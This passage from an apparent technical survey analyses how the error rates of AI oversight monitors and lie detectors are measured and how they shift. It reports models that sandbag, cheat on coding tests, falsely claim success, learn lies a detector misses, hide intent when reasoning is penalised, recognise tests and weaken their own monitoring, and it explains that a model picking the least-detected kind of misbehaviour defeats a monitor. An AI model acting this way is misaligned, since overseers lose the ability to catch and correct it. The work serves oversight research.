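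For hidden misbehaviour, then, the hit rate is harder to measure. NIST, the US standards agency, had people confirm each case of cheating that its transcript-reading tool reported. It still describes its figures as what the tool detected and warns that the tool may have missed some cases. The objection is correct when a kind of misbehaviour leaves no trace the monitor can read, because the alarms then put no useful upper limit on how common it is.

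Incident counts are even less useful without the total number of sessions. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public reports of misbehaving agents, 121 of them rated severe. Nobody has verified the reports or knows how many sessions they came from, so the rate could be one in 1,000 sessions or one in a million.

Tests that find nothing still put an upper limit on how often a behaviour occurs, provided that they resemble real use and the testers would have recognised the behaviour. By the same arithmetic that Gao used for false-alarm budgets, a clean record over 10,000 independent runs rules out rates above 3 in 10,000 with about 95% confidence. At a million sessions a day, that limit still allows 300 bad ones daily. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) makes the general point that developers should expect behaviour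 they never saw in testing to become prominent when the models are widely used.

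## Measuring an overseer's error rates

Estimates of precision and review hours start from a hit rate and a false-alarm rate. Testers measure both rates by running the overseer on cases already labelled good or bad. The accuracy of the measured rates depends on how many cases there are and how many are mislabelled. A badly chosen summary figure can also make the worse of two overseers look better.

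### Summary figures

Accuracy and AUROC are two common summaries. Machine-learning papers also often use F1, which combines precision with the hit rate H:

F1 = 2 × precision × H / (precision + H)

The blog post *CoT monitorability* rewrites this in terms of the base rate π and the false-alarm rate F:

F1 = 2πH / [π(1 + H) + (1 − π)F]

F1 depends on how often the watched model misbehaves. Suppose a monitor has a hit rate of 99% and a false-alarm rate of 1% on every model. Its F1 is 0.99 on a model that misbehaves 90% of the time and 0.66 on one that misbehaves 1% of the time, so the second model looks harder to monitor only because it misbehaves less often. (The post prints 0.33 for the second model, but its own formula gives 0.66.)

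*Monitoring Monitorability* avoids this with g-mean², the hit rate times the correct-pass rate (the share of good cases that the monitor leaves alone):

g-mean² = H × (1 − F)

The score doesn't depend on the base rate, and a monitor that flags everything or nothing scores zero. One that flags by coin flip scores 0.25, so a monitor can score above zero and still do no better than chance.

The table compares two monitors. The AUROC and the hit rate at a fixed false-alarm rate assume normal distributions with equal spreads.

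| | Monitor A | Monitor B |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 99% | 90% |
| False-alarm rate | 1% | 0.01% |
| Accuracy, half of cases bad | 99% | 95% |
| Accuracy, 1 in 10,000 bad | 99% | 99.99% |
| F1, half of cases bad | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| F1, 1 in 10,000 bad | 0.02 | 0.62 |
| g-mean² | 0.98 | 0.90 |
| AUROC | 0.9995 | 0.9998 |
| Hit rate at a 0.1% false-alarm rate | 94% | 97% |
| Precision, 1 in 10,000 bad | 1% | 47% |

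Monitor B discriminates better than Monitor A and would catch more at any shared false-alarm rate. But A scores higher on g-mean², and on accuracy and F1 when the test is balanced, because B has a stricter threshold. AUROC correctly ranks B higher, but the difference is so small that most papers would lose it in rounding.

A's g-mean² is 0.98 out of a possible 1, but at a base rate of 1 in 10,000 about 99% of its alarms are false. If its false-alarm rate fell to 0.01% with no loss of hits, its precision would rise from 1% to 50%, but its g-mean² would only rise to 0.99. OpenAI's researchers chose the measure to compare models that misbehave at different rates, and it suits that purpose, but it is a poor guide to whether a monitor is ready for use.

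*CoT monitorability* describes another weakness of g-mean², which gives the same score to a monitor with a 64% hit rate and no false alarms as to one with an 80% hit rate and a 20% false-alarm rate. The post's concern is the first monitor's misses. But in a million actions, 100 of them bad, the second monitor would catch only 16 more bad actions and raise about 200,000 false alarms. The second is better only if a miss is more than 12,500 times as bad as a false alarm.

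Moving the threshold also changes g-mean². A monitor with a d' of 2 scores 0.71 when its threshold is at the midpoint and 0.37 when the threshold is set for a false-alarm rate of 1%.

### Hit rates at very low false-alarm rates

Privacy researchers had a similar problem with membership inference attacks, which try to tell whether a particular record was in a model's training data. Papers usually judged these attacks by accuracy or AUROC. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) tested a simple attack that guesses "included" when the model's error on a record is low. On an image classifier, the attack was right 60% of the time in a test where half the images came from the training data, but it was good only at recognising images that did not. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1% it identified no training images, and it did no better than chance at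 any false-alarm rate below 20%.

Carlini and colleagues recommend reporting the hit rate at a fixed false-alarm rate of 0.1% or lower and plotting the whole ROC curve on logarithmic axes. False-alarm rates below 0.1% take up a thousandth of the graph's width on an ordinary axis, but two-fifths on a logarithmic axis from 0.001% to 100%. *LeakBoost* (2026), a paper on a newer attack, describes a focus on low false-alarm rates as the convention in recent work and treats AUROC as a supplement.

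Researchers have proposed the same standard for detectors of misaligned AI. Some of these detectors already have AUROCs of 97% to 99%, so AUROC barely distinguishes them. The case for the standard is somewhat different for overseers, though. A privacy attack succeeds if it exposes a few people with certainty, even if it misses everyone else, but an overseer that misses nearly all sabotage has failed. Overseers need low false-alarm rates because they check so many good cases, so the fixed rate should match the false-alarm rate they can tolerate, which may be more or less than 0.1%.

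### OpenAI's three kinds of test

*Monitoring Monitorability* measures how well a monitor can predict a property of a model's behaviour from what the model writes or does. The result depends on the monitor as well as the model. If a model reasons honestly in French and the monitor can't read French, it can't use the reasoning.

In the paper's *intervention* tests, the researchers change something in the prompt and ask the monitor whether the change influenced the answer. For example, they might add a hint that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is D. They run each question many times with the hint and many times without it. They always tell the monitor that the model saw the hint, so that the monitor's instructions don't reveal which runs included it.

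In these tests, nobody can tell whether the hint caused a particular answer, because a model that answers D after the hint might have chosen D anyway. Suppose it answers D 25% of the time without the hint. With the hint, it follows the professor 80% of the time and otherwise guesses among the four options, so it answers D 85% of the time. The 60-point increase implies that the hint caused at least 60/85, or 71%, of the D answers. The researchers give a monitor a full hit rate if it flags at least that share. But in this example the hint caused 80/85, or 94%, of the D answers, so a monitor could miss a quarter of those and still receive a full hit rate. This leniency disappears if the model never gives the hinted answer without the hint.

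The score for intervention tests multiplies this lenient hit rate by the geometric mean of the two correct-pass rates, for runs with and without the hint. Some later papers use only part of this score. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) uses the lenient hit rate alone, so a monitor that always blamed the hint would get a perfect score. *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) makes an omission that is easier to justify, leaving out the correct-pass rate for runs without the hint because that rate barely varied among the versions tested.

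In *process* tests, the monitor looks for the steps behind a correct answer. In one question, the model must calculate a muon's speed from its average lifetime and the distance it travels. Experts listed three valid ways to solve it, such as using the Lorentz factor. A model that answers correctly has almost certainly used one of them, so the monitor should find it in the reasoning.

These tests have no usable good cases, because the right method can still produce a wrong answer through an arithmetic slip. The researchers therefore set the correct-pass rate to 1, which means a monitor that always answered yes would score perfectly. They checked for this with a separate set of handmade examples. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026), which applies six of OpenAI's evaluations to 12 models, reports its process results as hit rates, which is clearer.

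*Outcome-property* tests are the closest to real oversight. The monitor predicts whether the model misbehaved, and the model's actions or final output show whether the prediction was right. In one test, the coding task is supposed to be impossible, so a model whose code passes every check must have cheated. In another, tools fail or vital information is missing, and the model misbehaves if it pretends to have finished.

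### Results with and without the model's reasoning

The monitor, usually GPT-5 Thinking, received one of three views of the model's work: only its chain of thought, only its actions and final answer, or everything. Its scores were middling with only the actions and answer, and much higher with only the chain of thought. It generally did best with everything. The choice of tests probably explains part of the gap between the first two views, since many tests require the monitor to work out why a model gave an answer, and an answer seldom includes the reason.

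Among the models tested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning was the least useful to the monitors, though they did relatively well when judging from its actions. All the monitors were OpenAI models, which may be better at interpreting the reasoning of other OpenAI models.

Many of the low scores in the outcome-property tests came from false alarms. The researchers had not set the monitors' thresholds on ordinary traffic, where they expect fewer false alarms. Their evidence for that expectation is mostly anecdotal and comes from similar monitors, which have not produced an unmanageable number of false alarms when used on OpenAI's internal coding agents. The main exception among the low scores was the test with failing tools, where the monitor missed real misbehaviour. A model needs little reasoning to claim that it finished a task, so its chain of thought may show no sign of the misbehaviour.

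The researchers also examined how the scores change with scale:

- Models that reasoned for longer were generally easier to monitor. A smaller model thinking for longer could match a larger model's ability and be easier to monitor, but at a higher computing cost.
- Reinforcement learning did little lasting harm in two large training runs. Scores rose early and then mostly held steady, with a marked dip midway through one run.
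- A weak monitor did better at watching a strong model when it had more time to think, and gained more from that time if it could read the model's reasoning.
- Asking the model follow-up questions and showing the monitor its reasoning about them also helped.

Two runs are limited evidence, and not all newer models have followed the pattern. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports results from the same suite with GPT-5.6 Sol as the monitor. GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol from its reasoning alone or from everything together, largely because its reasoning is shorter and less informative. It was easier to monitor from its actions alone.

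Some of the score differences in the system card are weak evidence about either model. On one test, Sol's lower score from actions alone came mostly from two misses. On the impossible coding tasks, Sol scored lower because the monitor raised false alarms about suspicious-looking work that the test did not count as cheating. On a third test, Astra scored higher because it hid a leak more clumsily, not because it was less inclined to hide it. OpenAI could find these explanations only by examining hits and false alarms separately and reading the transcripts.

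### The April 2026 correction for noise

Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* that noise caused a drop in the score on OpenAI's test for sandbagging (deliberately doing badly) late in one training run. Another possible explanation was that the model was learning to hide its reasons.

By that stage the model had almost stopped sandbagging. The original method kept every question on which the behaviour was more common with the intervention than without it. With 30 runs in each condition, chance alone produces such a difference on about half of the questions where the true effect is zero. The monitor correctly found no sandbagging in those runs, but the method counted its verdicts as misses.

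Keeping only questions with a statistically significant difference would remove most of the noise, but the remaining questions would tend to be those where chance had exaggerated the effect. Guan and colleagues therefore use 60% of the runs to decide whether a question has a large enough effect to count, and the other 40% to calculate the score. Late in training, fewer than 10% of the sandbagging questions passed this filter. That is below OpenAI's minimum for reporting a result, so the misleading scores were no longer reported.

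The outcome-property tests can use as few as three bad cases. A monitor that caught all three could still have a true hit rate as low as 37%, at the usual 95% confidence level.

### The August 2026 critique

In August 2026, outside researchers who had worked with the released tests published a critique. They ran the hint test on three DeepSeek models of different sizes, using the new filter and 100 random resamples of the runs, and found that few questions qualified.

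| Question set | Questions | Average share that qualified | Questions that qualified every time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME | 90 | 19–24% | 7–15 |
| GPQA | 445 | 16–17% | 24–31 |
| MATH | 500 | 3–5% | 2–6 |

A score based on so few questions is very uncertain. Different questions also qualify for different models, so two models' scores on the same set can come from largely different questions. A stronger hint would help, but a hint that changes one model's answers may not change another's.

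The critics also object that process tests give only hit rates, and that these tests count a miss against the monitor when a model finds a valid route the experts overlooked.

Their most damaging finding is that some of the supposedly impossible coding tasks were possible. OpenAI's method sets each limit by dividing the length or running time of a reference solution by some factor. One reference solution had 1,317 characters, which gave a limit of 96, but DeepSeek-V4-Flash wrote a correct solution in 93 characters. Other limits were so absurd that the model treated them as typing errors and changed them, and the critics found some of its arguments fairly convincing.

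The model's code passed every check in 72 of the critics' 750 runs, and under the test's rules, all 72 count as cheating. In the version with a time limit and an instruction not to cheat, all 14 passing solutions were honest. On the tasks with length limits, the monitor's score rose by about 17 percentage points when the critics counted only cheating without a good excuse.

The critics argue that only the outcome-property tests show how well monitors catch misbehaviour. *Monitoring Monitorability* defends the neutral tests, arguing that well-behaved models may supply too few bad cases to study, and finds some correlation between the kinds of test. Neutral tests are a reasonable way to track whether a model's reasoning remains readable, but a monitor's ability to spot the use of the Lorentz factor is weak evidence of its hit rate for sabotage.

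### Monitors built to detect scheming

Storf and colleagues wanted monitors that detect scheming, but real examples were scarce because models rarely scheme unprompted. They wrote a definition of scheming (the "constitution") and had language models use it to produce 2,000 transcripts, half of them showing an agent secretly pursuing its own goal. In one method, a single model wrote the whole transcript and revised it until another model judged it realistic. In the other, one model played the agent and another simulated its computer. The monitors were given the agent's actions but not its reasoning, and scored each transcript for suspicion from 1 to 10.

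The test used 7,500 transcripts of agents running real code in five sandboxed settings. In half of the transcripts, the agent had carried out a secret harmful task as instructed. Programs checked whether the harm had occurred, so the labels did not depend on a model's judgment. Storf and colleagues excluded the 49% of runs in which an agent had the secret task but did not complete it, so their results apply only to successful sabotage.

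One study scored monitors by their average hit rate across false-alarm rates from 0% to 20%. On this measure, a monitor that guesses at random scores 0.1 and a perfect one scores 1. Choosing the best of 15 prompts and three models gave scores of 0.853 and 0.866 on two sets of invented transcripts. Assuming equal spreads, 0.866 corresponds to a d' of about 2.6, with a hit rate of about 62% at a false-alarm rate of 1% and 32% at 0.1%. Both hit rates are rough extrapolations from the average.

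The answer format affected scores more than most of the refinements did. In one comparison, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.27 when it answered yes or no, 0.50 when the researchers averaged five such answers, and 0.91 when it gave a score from 1 to 10. Yes-or-no answers provide only one threshold, which may be in the wrong place. A hit rate of 95% with a false-alarm rate of 35% would produce a score of 0.27, so the model may have been discriminating well even when it answered yes or no.

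Rewriting prompts by hand or with optimisation software mostly did no better than choosing a good prompt. Training an open model, Kimi K2.6, on the invented transcripts didn't help either. At the highest training intensity, the model gave 87% of transcripts either a 1 or a 10, and so lost the intermediate ratings needed to choose a threshold. With gentler training it scored 0.91 overall, but between 0.74 and 0.99 in individual settings. (These figures aren't comparable with 0.866, because the Kimi test left out very long transcripts.) The researchers regard the training experiment as a small pilot that doesn't rule out better training methods.

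*Training Deliberative Monitors for Black-Box Scheming Detection* reports more encouraging results for training. Its trained version of Qwen3.5-27B, a fairly small open model, detected scheming better than Gemini 2.5 Pro and three small commercial models that were only prompted. This is compatible with Storf and colleagues' finding that training added little to a well-prompted version of the same model, because the comparison here is with other models. A cheap monitor that matches an expensive one is still useful, because a developer can afford to run it on more transcripts.

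### How many test cases are enough

If an overseer raises no false alarms on about 3,000 good cases, we can conclude with 95% confidence that its false-alarm rate is below 0.1%, using the formula that Gao used for false-alarm budgets. By the same formula, an overseer that misses none of 299 bad cases has a miss rate below 1%, at the same confidence. Reaching that conclusion takes 473 bad cases if the overseer misses one and 628 if it misses two.

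There are usually far more good cases than bad ones to test on, so published false-alarm rates tend to be much more precise than the hit rates reported with them. For Claude Code's auto mode, 40 false alarms in 10,000 commands mean a true rate of roughly 0.3% to 0.5%. Nine misses in 52 bad cases are consistent with a miss rate from about 9% to 30%.

Measuring a hit rate at a fixed false-alarm rate requires many good and bad transcripts. Storf and colleagues had 3,750 good transcripts, of which only three or four would score above a threshold set for a 0.1% false-alarm rate. A slightly different set of transcripts could therefore move the threshold and change the measured hit rate.

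The formula also assumes that cases are independent, and test sets often contain many variations on a few scenarios. Suppose a tester has 300 sabotage transcripts, 30 from each of ten scenarios, and the monitor's verdicts within a scenario have a correlation of 0.2. Statisticians divide the sample size by 1 + (30 − 1) × 0.2, or 6.8, so the 300 transcripts give about as much information as 44 independent ones. If the monitor caught all 300, the tester could conclude only that its miss rate is below about 7%. Adding new scenarios would help much more than adding transcripts from the same ten.

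### Wrong labels

More data can't fix wrong labels. Suppose a share a of the cases labelled bad are really good, and a share b of those labelled good are really bad. If the mislabelled cases otherwise resemble the rest of their true kind, the measured rates are

measured hit rate = (1 − a)H + aF

measured false-alarm rate = (1 − b)F + bH

A monitor with a true hit rate of 95% and a true false-alarm rate of 0.1% will have a measured hit rate of about 90% if 5% of the cases labeled bad are actually good, which is a tolerable error. But if just 1% of the cases labeled good are actually bad, its measured false-alarm rate will be about 1.05%, ten times the true rate, and most of its apparent false alarms will be hits.

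Labelling errors distort results more when the hit rate is reported at a fixed false-alarm rate. If 1% of the cases labelled good are actually bad, a monitor that catches more than 10% of bad cases will flag more than 0.1% of the "good" cases, and these will count as false alarms. So no monitor, however good, can have a measured hit rate above about 10% at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. Measuring false-alarm rates that low requires good cases with far fewer than one wrong label in a thousand.

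OpenAI's researchers encountered both kinds of wrong label. In two sabotage tests, their monitors often flagged agents that had tried to do harm and failed. The tests labelled those runs good, so the flags counted as false alarms until the researchers filtered some of them out. In the impossible coding tasks, the honest solutions were labelled "cheating", so each one that a monitor correctly passed counted as a miss.

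Wrong labels can also make a monitor look better than it is. If a language model assigns the labels and the monitor is a similar model, both may miss the same sabotage, which then counts as a correct pass. Storf and colleagues reduced this risk in their invented transcripts by telling the model that checked the labels, but not the monitor, what the agent had been instructed to do.

Correcting labels can introduce its own bias. *Monitoring Monitorability* reports that, outside the test with failing tools, the only misses found in the outcome-property tests seemed to be labelling errors. That is encouraging, but rechecking only the cases where the monitor and the label disagree can only raise the monitor's score. To find mistakes that the monitor and the label share, testers also have to recheck a random sample of the cases where the two agree.

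## How error rates change outside the test

A hit rate depends on both the overseer and the cases it is tested on. The main objection to reporting detection as a numerical rate is that the cases change after the test, and nobody knows the hit rate on the new ones. Someone who reads that a monitor catches 90% of sabotage may rely on it more than someone told only that sabotage is "detectable", and so be more badly misled.

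The cases an overseer judges can differ from those in the test for at least three reasons. The overseer may have to judge new data, such as the work of a different model. A developer may train a model on the overseer's verdicts, which changes what the model's misbehaviour looks like. Or a model may choose when to misbehave and pick the acts that the overseer is least likely to notice. New data can raise or lower error rates, but the other two mostly lower the hit rate.

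### New data

A change in the data can make a threshold unsuitable without affecting discriminability. Suppose a monitor has a d' of 3 and a threshold set for a 1% false-alarm rate, which gives a hit rate of 75%. If the scores of good and bad cases all rise by one standard deviation, the false-alarm rate becomes 9% and the hit rate 95%. If they all fall by one standard deviation, the rates become 0.04% and 37%. In both cases, d' is still 3. The fall is probably more dangerous, because the monitor's users see only that there are fewer alarms, which looks like an improvement.

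In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) observed error rates shift in both directions. They trained probes on a language model's internal activations to flag harmful prompts, and set each probe's threshold so that it flagged 1% of harmless prompts. Then they replaced the model with a later version and kept the same probes and thresholds.

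| Model before and after | False-alarm rate | Hit rate | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B → its chat version | 1.0% → 15.1% | 40% → 79% | 0.917 → 0.911 |
| Mistral-7B chat version 0.1 → 0.2 | 1% → under 0.1% | 74% → 37% | 0.978 → 0.973 |
| Phi-3-mini → Phi-3.5-mini | 1% → 1.2% | 73% → 74% | 0.978 → 0.977 |

The false-alarm rate at least doubled or halved in 11 of 18 comparisons, but the AUROC never moved by more than 0.006. Eight of the 11 came from a first set of nine comparisons, most of which replaced a raw model with its chat version, a bigger change than an ordinary update. In the other nine comparisons, nearly all between models that already had chat training, only three rates moved that much. The researchers also fed in the prompts differently in the two sets, so the kind of update may not fully explain the difference.

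A detector's error rates can change when the prompts change, even if the model stays the same. *Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model produce something it would normally refuse. The thresholds were set to give a 5% false-alarm rate on 200 curated instructions. On prompts from real users, one detector's false-alarm rate ranged from 12% to 27%, depending on the model. With so few calibration prompts, chance could have raised the rate to about 9%, but it is very unlikely to have raised it to 27%.

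A threshold that gives no false alarms during calibration may still give them on other kinds of cases. In *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026), a study of guardrails based on text similarity, the chosen thresholds gave no false alarms on 192 harmless cases. That result would normally rule out a false alarm rate above about 1.5%, but only for cases of the same kind. On 192 harmless cases built from different templates, the guardrail flagged 8% of one model's replies and 36% of another's. It also caught only one of the first model's 19 bad replies, so it did no better than chance on that model.

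Outside the test, discriminability can fall and the threshold can stop giving the intended error rates. *CURA* (Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor for agents that operate a desktop computer. The agent in the study failed 71 of 361 tasks and reported success in 64 of those failures. The monitor therefore does not rely on the agent's reports and instead checks for signs of trouble, such as long outputs, phrases like "going in circles" and screens unlike those in successful runs. It adds up the evidence step by step and raises an alarm when the total crosses a threshold. The threshold was set on successful runs to keep false alarms below 10%. The monitor caught 42% of failures, with a false-alarm rate of 6.6%.

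The researchers then applied the same monitor to runs in which a stronger model did the planning. The AUROC fell from 0.83 to 0.72. Assuming equal spreads, this means d' fell from 1.3 to 0.8. The monitor still distinguished failures from successes to some extent, but its false-alarm rate tripled. A rate of 6.6% would rise to about 20%.

Agents can also fail in different ways. Kumar and colleagues refitted the monitor to a much weaker agent, which tended to fail by repeating itself. The visual signals had helped most with the first agent, but adding them for this one gave a slightly lower AUROC than using the length of the run alone.

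A lie detector from FAR.AI, a research organisation, lost discriminability more clearly. In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026) trained probes to tell deceptive answers from truthful ones. In their main dataset, a model receives background that includes a sensitive fact, and a question related to that fact. They also trained probes on two other datasets and applied them to the main one. The table gives false-alarm rates at thresholds that caught 90% of the lies in the main dataset, along with d' calculated assuming equal spreads.

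| Model | Probe's training data | False-alarm rate | d' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | Matching data | 0.3% | 4.0 |
| Llama | Lies told under pressure (MASK) | 3.7% | 3.1 |
| Llama | Simple true and false statements | 14% | 2.4 |
| Qwen | Matching data | 1.9% | 3.4 |
| Qwen | Lies told under pressure (MASK) | 43% to 67% | 1.5 to 0.8 |

The hit rate is the same in every row, so a misplaced threshold can't explain these differences. The transferred probes were worse at telling lies from honest answers in the main dataset, and the worst of the Qwen probes flagged two-thirds of honest answers to catch nine-tenths of the lies. A probe could also fail on familiar questions if it had learned from answers written by other models. At high hit rates, such a probe flagged more than half of the truthful answers that an 8-billion-parameter Llama model wrote. Training the probe on the model's own answers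 reduced the problem.

### Training against the overseer

Hollinsworth and colleagues built their lie detector for use in training, as part of a method called SOLiD (Scalable Oversight via Lie Detectors). Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, introduced the method because expert reviewers are too expensive to check every answer. It works like this:

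1. The developer trains a lie detector on a small set of answers that experts have labelled truthful or deceptive.
2. The detector scores a much larger set of answers and flags the suspicious ones.
3. An expensive reviewer who can recognise lies judges the flagged answers. A cheap reviewer who is easily fooled judges the rest.
4. The developer trains a reward model to predict the reviewers' preferences.
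5. The main model writes answers of its own, and reinforcement learning makes it more likely to write the kind that the reward model scores highly. A penalty stops it from drifting too far from its starting version.

The experiments used a formula in place of reviewers. It gave an unflagged lie 2 points, a truthful answer 1 point and a flagged lie −1. If the detector's hit rate is H, a random lie from the dataset earns on average 2(1 − H) − H, or 2 − 3H. That is less than a truthful answer earns when H is above one-third, so a detector with a 60% hit rate would make lies score lower on average than truthful answers if that rate also held outside the dataset.

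Cundy and Gleave found that with hit rates below about 70%, the trained models gave deceptive answers to the overwhelming majority of questions, in some settings over 85%. Trial and error steers a model in training towards the lies that the detector misses, each of which earns the full 2 points. With hit rates above about 90%, the reward model had few undetected lies to learn from, and the trained models were mostly honest. Models that learned only from prewritten answers, with no trial and error, also stayed below 25% deception at realistic hit rates.

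Penalising a model's written reasoning can have a similar effect. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) reports that a model penalised in this way learned to hide its intent while it continued to cheat.

Hollinsworth and colleagues repeated the SOLiD experiment with models of up to 405 billion parameters. Even with a 99% hit rate during labelling, the rate of undetected deception was 34% for the Llama model with 1 billion parameters and 14% for the one with 405 billion. The detector must have caught fewer than 99% of the lies that the trained models told, because at that hit rate undetected lies could have made up at most 1% of their answers.

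But the 99% is a share of the lies in a prewritten dataset, while the 34% is a share of *all* the answers that the trained model gave. The model wrote these new answers after training that had rewarded undetected lies. One background described an activist whose personal data had leaked to the company she was protesting against. When she asked how the protest was going, one trained model warned her about police patrols and counter-protesters but left out the leak. The detector scored this answer 0.0009. A differently trained version of the model told her about the leak, and its honest answer scored higher, at 0.0043, so no threshold could have flagged the first answer without also flagging the honest one.

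The two figures also come from different thresholds. During labelling, the threshold was low enough to catch 99% of the dataset's lies. For the final measurement, the researchers counted a lie as detected only if it scored above 0.999, to compare all their models on the same scale. In the earlier study by Cundy and Gleave, that stricter threshold caught about 80% of the dataset's lies, so some of the "undetected" lies would probably have set off the detector at its original threshold.

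Some of this deception came from the models' starting versions rather than from learning to evade the detector. The penalty in the last step kept each model close to its starting version, and models that started out more deceptive ended up more deceptive. In most of the experiments, the starting point seems to have mattered about as much as the reward model's preference for undetected lies. Larger models started out more honest, which helps explain the drop from 34% to 14%. At high hit rates, the larger models had less undetected deception after reinforcement learning than before.

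The 14% is rather uncertain because the language model that decided which answers were deceptive agreed with human labels only 86% of the time. A truthful answer that it mistook for a lie would usually count as undetected deception, so labeling errors could account for a good part of the figure for the largest model.

### A model that chooses when to misbehave

The average hit rate depends on how often each kind of bad act appears in the test. If kind i makes up a share wᵢ of the bad cases and the overseer catches a share Hᵢ of that kind, then

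average hit rate = w₁H₁ + w₂H₂ + … + wₙHₙ

If a model uses only the kind of misbehavior that the overseer catches least often, the overseer's hit rate is the smallest of the Hᵢ, called the worst-case hit rate.

CURA's average hit rate of 42% combines rates of 61% on tasks that involve several applications, 22% on browser tasks and zero on the five failures in document editing and media playback. The agent was not trying to evade the monitor, so 42% is the right figure for its accidental failures. But if a model deliberately misbehaved only in the browser, the monitor would miss 78 acts in 100 instead of 58.

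These worst-case figures are uncertain because they rest on only nine browser failures, of which CURA caught two. A monitor with the same 42% hit rate on every kind of task would catch two or fewer of nine about one time in five. The lowest of several noisy estimates also tends to be too low. Still, the difference in this study has a plausible explanation, since the failures that CURA missed typically ended quickly, with little of the repetition it checks for.

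Jailbreak detectors varied even more. One detector that Tehabsim and colleagues tested had an average hit rate of 57% across twelve kinds of jailbreak, but its rates for individual kinds ranged from 3% to 96%. In 11 of 16 combinations of detector and model, the detector caught fewer than 20% of the jailbreaks of at least one kind, even though its AUROC for that kind was at least 0.85. Sometimes a small increase in false alarms is enough to fix a low worst-case hit rate. For one kind, accepting a false-alarm rate of 7.6% instead of 5.4% raised the hit rate from 11% to 100%.

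The worst-case rate is too pessimistic for a model that can't predict which actions its overseer will miss. The hit rate for such a model should lie between the worst case and the average. The least noticeable actions may also do little damage, so a developer should take the minimum hit rate only over actions that could cause serious harm. But the worst-case rate is too optimistic if the model takes a kind of action that nobody tested.

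A model's choices can also affect the tests. Apollo Research and others have reported that models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them. If a model behaves well whenever it recognises a test, testers will see it misbehave only in tests it fails to recognise, and that misbehaviour may differ from what it would do in ordinary use. In 2026 OpenAI also described agents that had weakened their own monitoring, though not necessarily in order to misbehave. A hit rate measured while the monitoring was intact does not apply to what such an agent does afterwards.

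### What survives and what can be repaired

Error rates can change outside the test, so a reported rate needs a description of the cases behind it. Going back to calling misbehaviour "detectable" would not solve this problem, because that verdict also came from a test on some set of cases, and it would stay the same if the hit rate fell from 90% to 40%.

After a shift, a detector often still ranks cases well, but its old threshold seldom still works. In the comparisons by Shire and Kim, the AUROC hardly moved. Some of the ranking survived even when a model was trained against the detector. Cundy and Gleave trained one model with a detector that caught only 57% of lies, and 93% of the model's answers were then deceptive. Nearly all of these deceptive answers scored below the detector's threshold, but many scored well above truthful answers. A lower threshold would have caught many of them,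 but with more false alarms. The Qwen probes show that the ranking can also deteriorate badly.

Repairing a false-alarm rate is fairly easy because it requires only good cases from the new setting. Shire and Kim reran stored harmless prompts through each updated model and reset the threshold to flag 1% of them. In all nine comparisons where they report the result, the average false-alarm rate returned to within about 4% of its target. The same prompts can show when a reset is needed. A check based on the mean and spread of their scores detected 92% of the cases in which the false-alarm rate had at least doubled or halved, compared with 2% for a check based on large drops in AUROC. The mean-and-spread check also raised a needless warning in 10% of the other cases.

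If nobody can recalibrate in time, a safety margin may help. *CARE* (2026), a safety layer for AI summaries of medical records, set a 15% limit on the error rate it controls, and its thresholds normally kept the rate well below that. When the researchers moved thresholds between datasets, the error rate stayed within the limit in 19 of 20 transfers and reached 15.5% in the other. But the formal guarantee no longer applied, and the transferred thresholds were inefficient, so the paper still advises recalibration.

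Recalibration can also greatly reduce the hit rate. When Tehabsim and colleagues reset one detector's threshold using real users' prompts, its false-alarm rate fell from an unintended 24% to 5%, but its average hit rate fell from 97% to 57%.

Measuring the current hit rate requires fresh bad cases. If a model has been trained against an overseer, these cases should come from the trained model, because the old dataset contains the lies that training has taught it to avoid. Cundy and Gleave also recommend keeping a second monitor out of training to check whether the model has adapted to the first. If a model may be choosing when to misbehave, testers need to search for the kinds of act that the overseer misses, and to examine real use as well as tests that the model might recognise.

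Fixing a weakness that testers find in a detector can create another. Tehabsim and colleagues gave one detector examples resembling a kind of jailbreak that it almost never caught. On one model, this raised the hit rate for that kind from 0.2% to 100% and lowered it by a few percentage points for the other kinds. On another model, the same change lowered the hit rate for the targeted kind and reduced the average for the other eleven from 47% to about 10%. After such a fix, a developer has to measure the hit rate for every kind again.

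## Graders that make errors in training and selection

When developers used lie detectors to label training data, a small share of missed lies was enough to make some of the trained models deceptive. In other experiments, models learned well from graders that were wrong 40% of the time. The outcome depends mainly on whether the model can learn to produce the answers that the grader wrongly accepts.

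### Learning from a pass/fail grader

In a common way of training models on maths and coding problems, the model writes several answers to each problem, and a grader passes or fails each one. A pass earns a reward of 1 and a fail earns 0. The training program then works out how much better or worse each answer did than the others in its group:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

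Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If every answer in a group gets the same reward, all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

Let p be the share of the model's answers that are correct, τ the share of correct answers that the grader accepts, and f the share of wrong answers that it accepts. The grader's hit rate is then 1 − f and its false-alarm rate is 1 − τ, so Youden's index, J, is τ − f.

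### Random errors and the sign of J

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out what happens when a grader's errors are random, so that every correct answer has the same chance of acceptance, τ, and every wrong answer has the same chance, f. The average reward is then m = pτ + (1 − p)f, and the standard deviation of the rewards is σ = √(m(1 − m)). In a large group, a correct answer has an expected advantage of (τ − m)/σ and a wrong one (f − m)/σ. Subtracting the second from the first gives

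expected advantage of correct over wrong answers = (τ − f)/σ = J/σ

Since σ is positive, the sign of J determines the direction of learning. Training makes correct answers more common when J is above zero and makes the model worse when J is below zero. When J is zero, the model drifts without improving.

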